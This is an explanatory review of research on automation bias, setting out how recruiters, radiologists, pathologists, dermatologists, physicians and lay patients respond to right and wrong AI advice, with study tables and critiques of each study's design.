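A more accurate AI might lead to worse decisions if people put in less effort when they use it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which this happens and tests it on 181 professional recruiters. In the model, a person can follow the AI without effort or make a fixed effort to find the right answer with certainty. When the AI is more accurate, the person is more often confident enough to skip that effort, including in some cases where the AI is wrong.

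Each recruiter judged 44 CVs for a job that required mathematical ability. The CVs described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew who was good at mathematics. Chance decided whether a recruiter worked alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their AI was, and let them practise with it and learn the right answers before the 32 CVs that counted. They earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Adding the estimated effect of each AI to the averages for recruiters without one gives:

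| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Over 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per CV | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

The clearest result was that recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent over ten seconds longer on each CV than those with the 85% accurate AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they did not open significantly more sections of each CV, so they may have thought longer about the same information.

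The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The two groups' shares of right decisions differ by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). When the score also counts how confident recruiters were, the difference is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Accounts of the experiment tend to omit this distinction. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026) calls the results "clear and striking" and reports simply that recruiters with the worse AI outperformed the others.

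Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers, that the recruiters deferred too little on this task. Those who used the 85% accurate AI scored 74%, so they would have done better by following it every time. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, because the recruiters' instructions for the two systems differed only in the percentage and a few words of praise. He is more optimistic about the effect on time.

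His objection also applies to the model. Dell'Acqua assumed for simplicity that a person who makes the effort always finds the right answer, and noted that a weaker assumption would preserve the basic tension. But recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, less often than either imperfect AI. More effort will not improve a decision if the person is still less accurate than the system. The experiment supports the claim that people spend less time when they believe an AI is better, but it gives little support to choosing a worse AI to keep them attentive.

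With newer systems, people may also check the output and still miss the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps by itself. Some of its outputs were correct, some failed visibly, and some had defects that gave no outward sign. Participants who missed these silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. They probably overestimated their chance of catching an error. The study did not vary the agent's overall accuracy, so it cannot show whether participants would have checked a more accurate agent less.

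### Whether checking less is a bias at all

Some researchers object to calling this complacency. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, argued in 2000 that the word serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor system design may be at fault. Their case is stronger when monitoring takes effort, because even someone who monitors a reliable system as much as is warranted will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore does not prove that the person monitored too little. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how much monitoring the error rate and the stakes called for, and show that the person did less.

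Many experiments can't show why people fail to check an AI's answers. Lijo discusses one in which management consultants used AI on a task the experimenters had chosen because the AI handled it badly. They worked faster than consultants without AI and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have correctly judged that little depended on the answer in an experiment and that a long check wasn't worth their time. Lijo points out that the published data fit both explanations.

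Even in the flight simulations by Parasuraman and colleagues, people's behavior could largely reflect a sensible division of attention. When they also had to steer, they had less attention left for watching the automated routine, and they had more reason to watch it when its reliability kept changing. However, the drop in detection after 20 minutes looks more like drifting attention than a decision.

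The case for a bias is stronger when people break a standard they themselves accept, as the airline pilots did when they shut down an engine on a false fire alert. They had other indicators to check, and a low error rate cannot justify ignoring evidence that is easy to check before a decision as serious as shutting down an engine.

A person who reasons well can also check too little because they are mistaken about how often the system errs. Lijo tested this by having one AI review the figures in short business briefs that another AI had drafted. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The result is not direct evidence about people, but it separates the effect of a false belief from tiredness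 and distraction, because Lijo changed only what the reviewer was told.

Moray and Inagaki's point about blame holds despite these replies. A clinician who skips a check because the hospital allows no time for it may be acting reasonably and may know the system's error rate, but the patient is still exposed to any error the check would have caught. Whether the clinician was biased matters for choosing a remedy, because better information can correct a false belief about the AI but cannot give the clinician time to check.

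## How clinicians respond to wrong AI advice

According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in clinicians comes from the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the AI was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

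| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but still misrated more than half of those mammograms. The inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, an error that in practice would send healthy women for further tests.

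The table does not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. For example, if these radiologists would have scored 60% alone, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. The breast-screening study described earlier had a baseline without AI, because its ten readers examined the same 60 cases with and without it.

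The radiologists in the mammography experiment also had good reason to trust the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which would happen only about 3% of the time with a system that is wrong in 30% of cases, so they were fair evidence that the system was much more accurate than it proved to be on the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion* adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings did not affect any patient. The experiment is strong evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in a screening clinic.

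### Physicians who had studied how AI fails

Training might protect doctors, since someone who knows how language models go wrong should be more willing to doubt them. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

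Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use their normal diagnostic resources and, if they wanted, a recommendation from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced). The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with clinically significant errors planted in three of the six.

Three physicians graded each answer without knowing which group it came from. They scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

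These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three vignettes where they saw the same advice, they differed by about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the wrong advice affected only those who consulted it, their scores on those three vignettes fell by about 40 points.

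Twenty hours of training was not enough to protect these physicians from wrong AI advice, even though they were free to ignore it. The trial does not show that training is useless, because it had no comparison group of untrained physicians, who might have done even worse. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians.

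### Whether the AI label matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that wrong information from any source would have had this effect. A wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague or in a referral letter can also mislead a doctor. The trial by Qazi and colleagues cannot rule this out, because it varied whether the advice was right but not where it came from.

Two more groups would show whether flawed advice does more harm when physicians think it comes from AI. They would receive the same texts, unaltered for one group and flawed for the other, but would believe that a human specialist had written them. If flawed advice lowered performance by 14 points under either label, the trial would be evidence that physicians follow bad advice in general. If it lowered performance more under the AI label, the difference would be the effect specific to automation. A fifth group with no advice would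 separate the harm of wrong recommendations from the benefit of right ones, which the mammography experiment could not do either.

Some evidence supports the objection. *Augmentation or erosion* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. But in Bruun and colleagues' experiment, palliative care clinicians moved further towards identical survival estimates when they believed an algorithm had produced them. The first experiment involved making a diagnosis and the second estimating a probability, so the label may matter for some kinds of advice and not for others.

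Doctors may be too ready to accept any confident answer, whether it comes from an AI or a colleague. If so, teaching them about the weaknesses of language models addresses only part of the problem. A wrong diagnosis does the patient the same harm whoever suggested it, but an AI's errors can spread further than a colleague's because the same flawed system may advise thousands of doctors.

### When the AI is rarely wrong

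In these experiments the advice was wrong in a third or a half of the cases that counted. To learn how clinicians respond to the errors of a highly accurate system, researchers need a real AI that makes its own mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with eight pathologists at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou, China. Each pathologist diagnosed the same 658 cases in two rounds four weeks apart, once with the AI's answer displayed and once without it. Half of the pathologists, chosen at random, had the AI in the first round.

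The pathologists answered four kinds of question: whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there, whether tissue taken during an operation was malignant, which of two common types of lung cancer a patient had, and which organ a tumour had come from. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, their median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds, and their average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10.

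The eight pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the AI, which was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). In 93 of those 120 (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's error. Guo and colleagues describe this as adopting the erroneous label, and call for displays that help pathologists judge when to trust the AI.

But the same pathologists had also diagnosed those cases without the AI, and had mostly got them wrong then too. The published counts give this breakdown:

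| Diagnosis without the AI | Diagnosis with the AI | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 22 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

The pathologists were right in 34 of the 120 readings without the AI and in 26 when shown its wrong answer. The AI's errors therefore caused a net loss of eight correct diagnoses, far fewer than one might infer from the 93 matches.

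Three of the four questions had only two possible answers, so any pathologist who was wrong when the AI was wrong necessarily gave the same answer. On these questions, the pathologists gave the AI's wrong answer in 39 of 64 readings (61%) without seeing it, and in 45 of 64 (70%) when they had seen it. Deference can account for the increase, but not for the errors pathologists made without seeing the AI's answer.

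The counts may hide some deference on the fourth question, which had five possible organs. A pathologist who wrongly chose the breast when working alone might have switched to the AI's wrong choice, the bowel, and the counts would show only that the pathologist was wrong both times.

The AI may not have caused all 12 lost diagnoses. Pathologists also went from right to wrong in 20 readings where the AI was right, so part of the change is ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same slide. The 120 readings also come from just 15 cases, each read by all eight pathologists, and a different 15 cases might have given a quite different result.

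The trial's more worrying implication for human oversight is that pathologists who never deferred to the AI would still have caught fewer than a third of its errors. Without the AI, the pathologists were right in 34 of the 120 readings where it was wrong. They would have been right in about 100 if their errors had been independent of the AI's, but they tended to misread the same slides as the AI.

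The pathologists made far more errors by not following the AI than by following it. They made 438 wrong diagnoses while using it, and the AI's answer was right in 344 of those cases. When their final diagnosis differed from the AI's, they were right in only 26 of 371 readings (7%). They would have scored 97.7% if they had copied the AI every time.

### Dermatologists who hardly moved

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025) found still stronger resistance among 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience, recruited mainly through a German professional association. The dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and it was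 right on 19 of the 24 images.

The dermatologists' accuracy rose only from 64% to 65% with the AI's advice. It would have been 79% if they had always followed the AI. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to a correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10%. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept it in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 86%.

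The high RSR mostly reflects how seldom the dermatologists moved towards the AI's advice at all, rather than skill at spotting its errors. They gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 14% of cases, more often than they took up right advice. Küper and colleagues found that the dermatologists moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice, but the average movement was about a tenth of the distance in both cases. The volunteers who judged hotel reviews showed the same pattern.

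The scoring also contributed to the low RAIR. A rating counted as correct only if it was at most 40 for a benign lesion or above 60 for a malignant one. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 after the AI correctly rated a lesion as malignant had taken the advice seriously but still counted as wrong. Few dermatologists can have moved that far, though. Someone at 30 who moves a tenth of the way towards an AI rating of 80 ends up at 35.

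Küper and colleagues suggest that the dermatologists relied on their own expertise, were cautious because medical decisions carry high stakes, and did not trust the system much. The AI gave only a number, without reasons. The dermatologists may also have overrated themselves. A doctor who expects to be right 85% of the time has little reason to follow an AI that is right 80% of the time, and these dermatologists did not learn how they had done until the end.

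Doctors can also gain little from a language model that outperforms them. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through complex vignettes. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues proposed that the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. The physicians in Pakistan, by contrast, received a finished recommendation for every case.

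### Why the results differ so much

Three studies of medical decisions give enough detail to compare how often clinicians adopted correct advice with how often they gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice. The pathologists' reading without AI counts as their first answer here, although it took place weeks before or after their reading with AI.

| Study | Share of AI answers that were wrong | Took up right advice | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice |
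|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues (dermatology questions) | 13% | 64% | 35% |
| Guo and colleagues (lung tissue) | 2% | 59% | 35% |
| Küper and colleagues (skin images) | 21% | 10% | 14% |

The AI's error rate explains surprisingly little about how often clinicians give up right answers. The pathologists, whose AI was wrong in only one case in 44, did so about as often as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, whose assistant was wrong in one case in eight. If the error rate alone governed deference, the pathologists should have been by far the easiest to mislead. Their figure rests on only 34 readings, however, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also doesn't refute the experiments in which people checked a more accurate system less, because those varied the error rate while keeping the task the same.

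People may also be slow to learn that an AI is often wrong, even from direct experience. In the pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, more than half of the recommendations were wrong and participants got feedback on each one, but their trust fell by only about half a point on the seven-point scale over the session.

Specialty does not explain the differences either. Two of the three studies concerned skin disease, yet their results differed the most. In one, physicians answered written questions and could read the passages the AI cited, while in the other, dermatologists looked at images and the AI gave them only a number. The kind of task and the form of the advice are more likely causes, although the studies differed in many other ways.

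*Augmentation or erosion* suggests that how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice depends on how hard the advice is to check. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, but a diagnosis in fluent prose may take as much reasoning to check as to reach, so a doctor cannot easily tell when to accept it. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that none of the studies it reviewed had tested directly.

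An experiment on brain scans fits the idea. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). Some of its marks were false. On the scans with false marks, the number of times readers called the scan unremarkable changed as follows:

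| Readers | Without the AI | With the AI's false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without the AI, the three groups did about equally well on these scans, so experience affected only how they handled the false marks. One mark was on an artery that divides and rejoins, a harmless variation that an experienced reader may recognise on a second look. However, the groups were small, and in the mammography experiment wrong AI advice misled even the very experienced radiologists.

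Experience reduced deference in other studies too, but its effect on accuracy depended on the quality of the advice. In the study by Küper and colleagues, more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, so they followed less of its wrong advice but also less of its right advice. Those with more than five years' experience gained as much from the AI as their juniors. In the lung trial, junior pathologists gained 12.5 points from the AI and senior ones 4.4, mainly because the juniors had many more errors to correct.

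The difficulty of checking cannot be the whole explanation, because the dermatologists were given no reasons they could check and still ignored the AI. When people cannot check an answer, they have to decide whom to trust, and those confident in their own judgment may ignore the AI. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists who were more confident in their first rating took less account of the advice. The dermatologists had also given their own rating before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

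Some of what these studies count as deference may be clinicians re-examining the evidence after the AI points something out. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for changing a mammogram rating after seeing an AI's output. The reasons were split fairly evenly between noticing something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their own first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When residents changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was trust in the AI, which does not involve re-examining the evidence.

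### Why deferring can be reasonable for a busy clinician

Doctors in a clinic have other patients waiting, unlike most participants in an experiment. The pathologists in the lung trial saved about 19 seconds per case with the AI, so a five-minute conversation with a colleague about a doubtful slide would use up the time saved on 16 cases. They were also right in only 7% of the readings where their diagnosis differed from the AI's, so a pathologist with no evidence against the AI's answer would usually have done best to accept it.

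Clinicians short of time would do better to check only the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Guo and colleagues recorded how confident the AI was in each answer but did not show this to the pathologists. All of the AI's errors were among the 242 cases where it was least confident, and it was right on the other 416. But looking at the slides again might not have helped much, since the pathologists working alone were usually wrong on the cases the AI got wrong. They probably needed new information for those cases, such as another laboratory stain.

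Hospitals often adopt AI to reduce workload, which limits how much checking they can expect from clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion* describes MASAI, a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. That saving would be lost if radiologists repeated all of the AI's work. The lighter workload did not appear to harm patients. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and the rate of cancers found between screenings was no worse.

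There is less direct evidence on how time pressure affects deference. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per vignette and the other group no limit, but the groups also read different vignettes, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of time. The flight simulations by Parasuraman and colleagues are more informative about workload. A doctor who is answering calls while reviewing AI output is in much the same position as the participants who had to steer while monitoring the automated routine.

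Deferring to save time is reasonable only if the system is accurate, and an individual doctor cannot easily tell whether it is. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see how accurate the model was overall.

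An AI's accuracy on one task is also a weak guide to its accuracy on another. The lung pathology AI did very well on the four questions in the trial. But when Guo and colleagues used it to predict whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes in new patients at the same hospital, it wrongly predicted spread in 95 of the 300 patients who had none. A pathologist who had learned to trust it on tumour types could easily have trusted it too much when predicting lymph node spread.

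#### The work of overriding

A doctor who disagrees with an AI may have to explain why in the patient's record, and agreeing may take a single click. This small difference can shift decisions. Suppose that a wrong final answer does 100 units of harm, whether the doctor or the AI is to blame, and that writing the explanation takes effort equivalent to 2 units. Overriding is worthwhile when:

(chance the AI is wrong − chance it is right) × harm > effort of the explanation

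A doctor who gives full weight to the harm should override the AI once the chance that it is wrong exceeds 51%. A doctor who feels only a tenth of the harm will wait until the chance exceeds 60%. Between those two thresholds, the second doctor accepts an answer that is probably wrong. The example assumes that the doctor has already examined the case, so the extra deference comes entirely from the paperwork for overriding.

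According to *Augmentation or erosion*, Daniel Sokol proposed a more even-handed rule in a September 2026 opinion article. Whether clinicians accept or reject an AI's recommendation, they should be able to justify the decision on grounds other than the AI having produced it, and should record their reasons. If both choices require the same note, clinicians no longer save paperwork by agreeing. But the rule would add work to every case, including the great majority in which an accurate AI is right, and busy doctors might just write a stock phrase.

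#### Liability in both directions

A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. Malpractice law generally judges doctors by the customary standard of care, and *Augmentation or erosion* explains that AI has left this standard unsettled. It is not yet customary to use AI, or negligent not to use it.

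Sokol reports that the first negligence claims naming AI as a possible factor have reached NHS Resolution, which handles such claims against England's public hospitals and doctors. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI.

Overruling the AI may look legally riskier to a doctor than accepting its advice. If the doctor dismisses a shadow that the AI flagged on a lung scan, the record contains a warning that the doctor overruled, whereas if the doctor accepts a wrong all-clear, the patient's lawyer has to argue that a careful doctor would have doubted the system. Doctors who see the risks this way may defer even when their own reading is more likely to be right. Deference did not keep the Sampson case out of court, and how much it protects doctors depends on how courts and jurors see the two kinds of mistake.

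Doctors can often avoid the choice by ordering another test, which protects them from both possible accusations. When there is real doubt, another test may also be the best care, as in the earlier example where testing eight patients recovered nearly all the answers that deference would have lost. *Augmentation or erosion* offers as an untested hypothesis that AI will increase defensive testing, which doctors order mainly to protect themselves. If this happens, some patients will undergo scans and biopsies because a doctor and an AI disagreed, even when the doctor had good reason to think the AI was wrong.

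## How patients respond to AI medical advice

A doctor who doubts an AI's answer can often order another test, while a patient using a chatbot at home can search the web or try to see a doctor. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, and 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

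Other surveys give somewhat lower figures, depending on their timing and questions. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that 25% of the more than 5,500 adults in a late-2025 Gallup survey used AI for this purpose. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier.

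Surveys provide less evidence about whether people check the answers. An earlier poll by KFF (2026), of 1,343 adults in February and March, found that 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health in the past year later saw a doctor or other health professional. Young adults were less likely to do so. Among people aged 18 to 29, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had asked but not then seen anyone, so more than half of the young users had no follow-up. Follow-up visits are only a rough measure of checking, because some people would have seen a doctor anyway, and minor questions, such as how to treat a blister, don't need a second opinion.

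Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About 19% of these users said they had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, and 48% said they had followed its advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. These figures are a weak guide to current behaviour because the sample of chatbot users was small and the survey dates from a time when fewer people used chatbots for health.

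People who use chatbots for health generally think the chatbots can be wrong. Pew Research Center (2026), which also ran the June survey, surveyed 5,111 adults in October 2025. According to Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated chatbots' health information as extremely or very accurate, while nearly half called chatbots very convenient. But many users may overrate their ability to spot mistakes. In KFF's May poll, 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true information from false.

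### Why asking a chatbot is often sensible

Speed is the most common reason people give for asking AI about their health. In KFF's earlier poll, 65% of users said wanting quick information was a major reason, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately. Nineteen percent could not afford to see a health professional, and 18% had no regular one or could not get an appointment. That last figure was 38% among users under 30.

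GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that treats patients' growing use of chatbots as a sign of failing access to care. The surveys only partly support this. Cost matters most to poorer users, and a third of those with household incomes below $40,000 gave it as a major reason for using chatbots. But Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. Evidently, many people who could see a doctor also ask a chatbot, or ask one first.

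Chatbots also have advantages over a web search. A search returns scattered pages that a lay reader has to piece together, and it can list rare and frightening diseases first. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), users value chatbots for combining information into one explanation, adapting it to their details and answering follow-up questions.

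The answers are often good, too. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* describes a contest in which people put their own health questions to a chatbot of their choice. Nine physicians judged nearly 76% of the answers accurate, even though the chatbots included older, weaker models such as ChatGPT-3.5. Only 5% of the users in Kikuchi and colleagues' survey said the information was not helpful.

For many questions, checking a chatbot's advice with a doctor costs more than the likely benefit is worth. Suppose that a visit costs a patient $150 in fees and lost pay, and that the chatbot gives bad advice on one question in 20. Even if the doctor would catch every error, the visit is worthwhile only if an error would do more than $3,000 worth of harm on average. A patient can reasonably stay at home with a mild rash but should see a doctor about chest pain.

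This reasoning works only if patients know how serious their problem might be, which is often what they are asking the chatbot. If the chatbot wrongly calls a dangerous symptom harmless, it also removes the patient's reason to check the advice. Radiologists don't face this problem in the same way, because they receive the scan whether or not the AI finds anything on it.

### Whether patients can tell good answers from bad

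*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lay people notice when an AI's medical answer is poor. The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, an online forum where doctors reply. Four physicians judged the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. They then ran three experiments with about 100 people each, using 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

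In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time, as they would have been by tossing a coin. In the second, they rated answers without being told the source, imagining that they were the patient:

| Average rating | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
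| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |

People rated the AI's weaker answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. In the third experiment, people were randomly told that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The label made little difference overall, although people trusted the AI's accurate answers more when told a doctor had written them.

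The doctors' answers set a low standard for comparison. The doctors were replying to strangers on a forum, in about 47 words on average, and some of their replies are hard to follow. One, on how an athlete should tape his fingers, has several spelling mistakes and doesn't make clear which method to use. In a consultation, the patient could have asked what the doctor meant. Six other physicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them and found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Lay people who rated the two about equally therefore roughly agreed with the physicians.

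The comparison between the AI's better and worse answers is more informative about over-reliance. People rated the worse answers only slightly lower, and their willingness to follow the advice fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. However, some of the worse answers may not have been very bad, because an answer could be placed in the low-accuracy group without any physician calling it wrong. This happened if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said it was accurate. Shekar and colleagues also found that physicians rated the AI's answers lower when they knew an AI had written them, and three of the four physicians who did the original sorting were in the group that knew.

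The experiments used GPT-3, which is several generations out of date. Participants rated single answers to other people's questions and could not ask follow-up questions, and nobody observed what they would have done if they had been ill. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that lay people judge medical accuracy poorly than that patients act on dangerous advice.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study of newer chatbots, also supports the first claim. Five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might ask them. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay people rated all three favourably and hardly distinguished between them. Lay people found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians had judged them more accurate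 and complete. Ten lay raters are too few to give a reliable estimate. The physicians also flagged very few fabrications, so the lay raters had fewer serious errors to miss than Shekar and colleagues' participants.

### How a right answer gets lost

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 British adults had to hold the conversation themselves instead of rating answers. Participants were given one or two of ten vignettes and asked to imagine that they were the patient at home. In one vignette, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

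Researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. They also gave each full vignette directly to the models. On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and people without them in 47%, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.

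The transcripts show where the right answer disappeared:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full vignette | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop, of about 26 percentage points on average, happened because the models did not get the information they needed or did not use it well. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. The Decoder reports that one participant didn't say where the pain was, and Command R+ missed gallstones.

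The second drop was larger, at 34 points or more, and came from participants whose final answers left out a relevant condition the chatbot had mentioned. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

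Much of the second drop was due to under-reliance on the chatbot, so over-trust alone can't explain these results. If participants had copied every condition the chatbot mentioned, about 69% of their answers would have included a relevant one, twice the actual share. However, the scoring favours copying, because an answer needed only one relevant condition, however many wrong ones it included, and a patient who copied the whole list would still not know which condition to worry about.

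Some participants trusted the chatbot too much. Two of them explained their choices as if the model were a person, one remarking that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In the severe headache case, a bleed around the brain, two people sent similar messages and got opposite advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints one of these exchanges. The user reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and pain from light, and GPT-4o suggested migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. The user had left out that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign, but the model was also at fault, because a stiff neck and pain from light were reason enough to send the user to hospital.

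Naming a condition also matters less to most patients than knowing where to go for care. The models alone got this right in only 56.3% of cases. People using them got it right in fewer than 44.2%, about as often as people without them, and both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Using the models also made people worse at naming conditions.

The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and some may have typed less than they would have if they had been in pain. People who are really ill know their symptoms without having to find them in a text, although fear may make them worse at describing their symptoms. The ten vignettes covered common conditions that people may recognise without help, so a chatbot could be more useful for a rare disease.

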